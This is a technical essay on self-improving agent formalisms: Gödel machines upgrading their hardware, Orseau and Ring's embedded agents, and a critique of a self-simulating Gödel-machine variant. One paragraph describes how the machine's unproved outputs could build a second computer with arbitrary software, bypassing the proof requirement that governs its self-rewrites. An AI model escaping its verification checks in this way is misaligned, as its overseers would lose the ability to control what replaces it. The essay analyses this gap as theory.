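### Building a faster computer

Schmidhuber sees no reason a Gödel machine should not augment its own hardware, as in his example of the ten-year investment. He notes that the proof needs axioms restricting how the environment can behave. The proof's other requirements depend on where the new computer ends up.

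If the new computer stays in the environment, the machine sends it problems through *y* and reads the answers through *x*. F does not change, so the hardware axioms remain true. The environment axioms must describe how the outputs move materials, what the finished device computes, and how long it takes. Suppose the device is 1,000 times as fast as the machine, and sending a problem and reading the answer takes 2,000 cycles. A calculation that took the machine 1,000,000 cycles now takes 3,000, but one that took 2,000 now takes 2,002. The machine can prove all of this because the new computer is part of the environment.

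If the machine replaces its own processor, the old hardware axioms no longer describe the computer. A designer could avoid this by writing F to cover both processors and letting Env determine which one is installed, so that F stays the same after the swap. But the designer would need to know the new processor in advance, or supply enough physics for the machine to derive how any circuit it might build would behave.

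Replacing the processor also causes a problem if *time* counts operations. Suppose the new processor is ten times as fast, so that an hour has ten times as many cycles. If the axioms give a reward of 1 unit per cycle for standing still, the machine can prove that the faster processor multiplies this reward by ten, although nothing outside has improved. Axioms that give fuel consumption per cycle cause the same problem. *time* would have to count something that the replacement doesn't change, such as the ticks of a separate quartz crystal, and the axioms would have to give the number of operations per tick.

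The machine could also use new hardware to get around the proof requirement, which applies only to rewrites made through *switchprog*. The policy's outputs need no proof, and they might build a second computer and load it with any software. Theorem 4.1 does not cover replacement by this route. A participant in the 2010 discussion noticed the resulting asymmetry between programs the machine would install in itself and programs it would let replace it in some other way.

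Proving that an outside successor would be useful may be harder for the machine than proving that a rewrite would be. The successor has its own proof searcher, whose mistakes do not cancel out as they do when a rewrite leaves the searcher unchanged. The Löbian obstacle therefore arises again.

### An environment that computes the agent

*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) proposes a measure of intelligence for agents that are entirely part of their environment. It begins with a "space-embedded" agent, whose code and memory lie in the environment. At each step, the agent's program proposes a program for the next step, and the environment determines which program the agent actually gets. The two may differ, for example because a person has installed new sensors or more efficient code.

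An outside device does this agent's computing and returns each result instantly, however much work it takes. The agent is therefore part of the world in space but not in time, the reverse of the Gödel machine.

An environment that can read the agent's code can also treat agents unequally. Orseau and Ring point out that for every agent there is an environment that never rewards it but gives every other agent 1 unit of reward per step. Therefore, no agent that learns from rewards can do as well as all others in every environment, even in the long run. In Schmidhuber's examples, the environment can tell machines apart only by their outputs.

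To embed the agent in time as well, Orseau and Ring remove the outside device and let the environment carry out the agent's computation. The value of a history is then

V(π_<t) = Σ ρ(π_t | π_<t) · [γ_t·u(π_1:t) + V(π_1:t)]

π_t is the content of the agent's part of the world at step t, and π_<t is its contents at all earlier steps. The sum runs over all possible contents π_t, and ρ gives the probability of each. The utility u lies between 0 and 1, and γ_t is the weight of step t. The best agent is the initial program π_1 with the highest value among those of at most a given length.

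The formula contains no separate actions, no observations and no limit on computing time, because ρ already determines how much computing the agent gets done. One of Orseau and Ring's examples uses the Game of Life, a grid of live and dead cells that all change together by a fixed rule. The agent starts as a square of cells, and its utility is 1 as long as a certain pattern in it, its "heart", survives. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, can destroy the heart, and the cells that do the agent's computing are just as vulnerable. A glider moves one cell diagonally every four steps, so the agent has about 100 steps to detect and deal with one 25 cells away.

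Orseau and Ring claim that a Gödel machine cannot, "even in principle", predict changes that outsiders make to its code. In a footnote they allow an exception for a special protocol, in which outsiders propose new code along with a proof that the machine can check. The claim is too strong for Schmidhuber's general equation. Since F depends on Env, a designer could add the axiom that pressing a certain switch replaces part of *p* with new code. In another footnote, they say only that the machine, as currently defined, cannot predict or control how its actions affect its own physical device. This is fairer, since Schmidhuber's example axioms don't cover such effects.

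Orseau and Ring's agent need not model its own running time. The utility and the weights appear in the definition of V, but Orseau and Ring note that the agent need not represent them. For example, cells in the Game of Life might dodge gliders by reflex. A Gödel machine, by contrast, can derive its own running time, although its model leaves out where its computer is located. A Gödel machine's initial software could be a candidate for π_1, and its value would then reflect every step it spent on proofs. But the formula gives no method for finding the best candidate, so the programmers must find it themselves.

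Full embedding does not remove the difficulties with successors. In the abstract reproduced in MIRI's *New paper* (2014), Fallenstein and Soares say Orseau and Ring's framework fits the real world better than the traditional one. But they warn that the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox can arise when an agent sees its future versions as an ordinary part of the environment.

### A program that simulates itself

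A program could also take its own running into account by simulating itself. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, construct such a program, claim that a version of it is equivalent to the Gödel machine, and conclude that the global optimality theorem applies to that version too.

Zhang and colleagues base their construction on the logician Stephen Kleene's second recursion theorem. It guarantees that, for any procedure that turns the text of one program into the text of another and always finishes, some program computes the same function as its own transformed version. They choose a procedure that simulates a program for at most h steps, evaluates a record of the simulation, and outputs a modified text. The theorem then yields a program that simulates, evaluates and modifies itself. The modified program runs in the next stage and repeats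 the process.

To match the Gödel machine, they replace the evaluation with a search through the record for a valid proof of a target theorem whose cycle t1 has not yet passed. The part that modifies the text becomes a proof searcher, which applies the proved *switchprog*. If the program finds no proof by the end of a stage, it leaves its text unchanged.

Zhang and colleagues call two systems rewrite-equivalent if they start with the same code, make the same rewrites in the same order, and respond to the same inputs with the same outputs between rewrites. They argue that every Gödel machine is rewrite-equivalent to one of their programs, and vice versa. Since each rewrite depends on a proof of the same target theorem, they conclude that each rewrite is globally optimal in Schmidhuber's sense.

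This definition does not include the number of cycles between rewrites, and Kleene's theorem concerns what a program computes, not how fast it does so. In a separate theorem on the limits of foresight, Zhang and colleagues assume a utility that depends only on the function a program computes. Under that utility, the three-instruction and four-instruction versions of the loop are equally good. Schmidhuber's utility is a sum over cycles, so it distinguishes them.

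### What the simulation costs in cycles

A slow simulation would do no harm in Hutter's model, but Schmidhuber's environment keeps running while the machine computes. Suppose the simulator takes 10 real cycles for every simulated one, and an answer is due every 100 real cycles. A policy that takes 20 cycles per answer earns every reward when run directly, but in the simulator it takes 200 real cycles and misses every deadline. The two systems then receive different inputs, so the condition for rewrite equivalence fails.

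Even without such deadlines, the simulated machine has less time than its axioms imply. Suppose both systems have a lifetime of 10,000,000 real cycles, and their software earns 1 unit for each of its own cycles. A *switchprog* would earn nothing for 50,000 cycles and 1.2 units per cycle after that, so it is worth running if more than 300,000 cycles remain. The ordinary Gödel machine proves this at cycle 800,000, when 9,200,000 cycles remain, so it is right to switch.

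The simulating program finds the same proof at real cycle 8,000,000. It has 2,000,000 real cycles left, enough for only 200,000 simulated ones. Switching would earn it 1.2 units in each of 150,000 simulated cycles, or 180,000 in total, while carrying on would earn 200,000. Zhang and colleagues give the program the same axioms as the machine it matches, so it still proves the target theorem, switches, and ends up with 20,000 fewer units. The axioms are consistent, but they describe a computer ten times as fast as the one the program has.

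Running in stages also wastes time. In Zhang and colleagues' design, if a proof specifies a cycle t1 in the middle of a stage, the program discards the simulated cycles after t1 and starts the next stage from t1. With stages of 1,000 simulated cycles and t1 at the 300th, it discards 700 simulated cycles, which took 7,000 real ones. It can delete its record of them, but it cannot set the hardware clock back or undo any outputs it sent during those cycles.

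The designer could correct the axioms by describing the real computer, including the simulator. The program would then not prove the target theorem at real cycle 8,000,000, and Theorem 4.1 would apply to it, as to any Gödel machine with true axioms. But it would not make the same rewrites as the faster machine it was supposed to match, because at least one of those rewrites is not worth making on the slower computer. The theorem's guarantee, measured in cycles, holds only if the axioms describe the computer that the program actually runs on.

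Zhang and colleagues write in their discussion that such a program "inevitably forfeits global optimality" and approaches it only as h grows without limit. This need not contradict their theorem if "global optimality" means the best possible program in the discussion and Schmidhuber's comparison with further search in the theorem. But a longer simulation also takes longer to run. In the example, a stage of 1,000,000 simulated cycles would last for the machine's whole life, so the program would never make a rewrite.

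Running the software directly instead of simulating it would make it ten times as fast, which is probably the most valuable rewrite available. But the copied axioms describe a machine without a simulator, so no proof from them can show that removing the simulator would help. Zhang and colleagues also prove that every successor in what they call a viable sequence keeps the self-simulating form, so a program that removed the simulator would leave the class their theorem covers. A machine that stays in that class keeps a constant slowdown of the kind that Schmidhuber wanted the Gödel machine to be able to remove.
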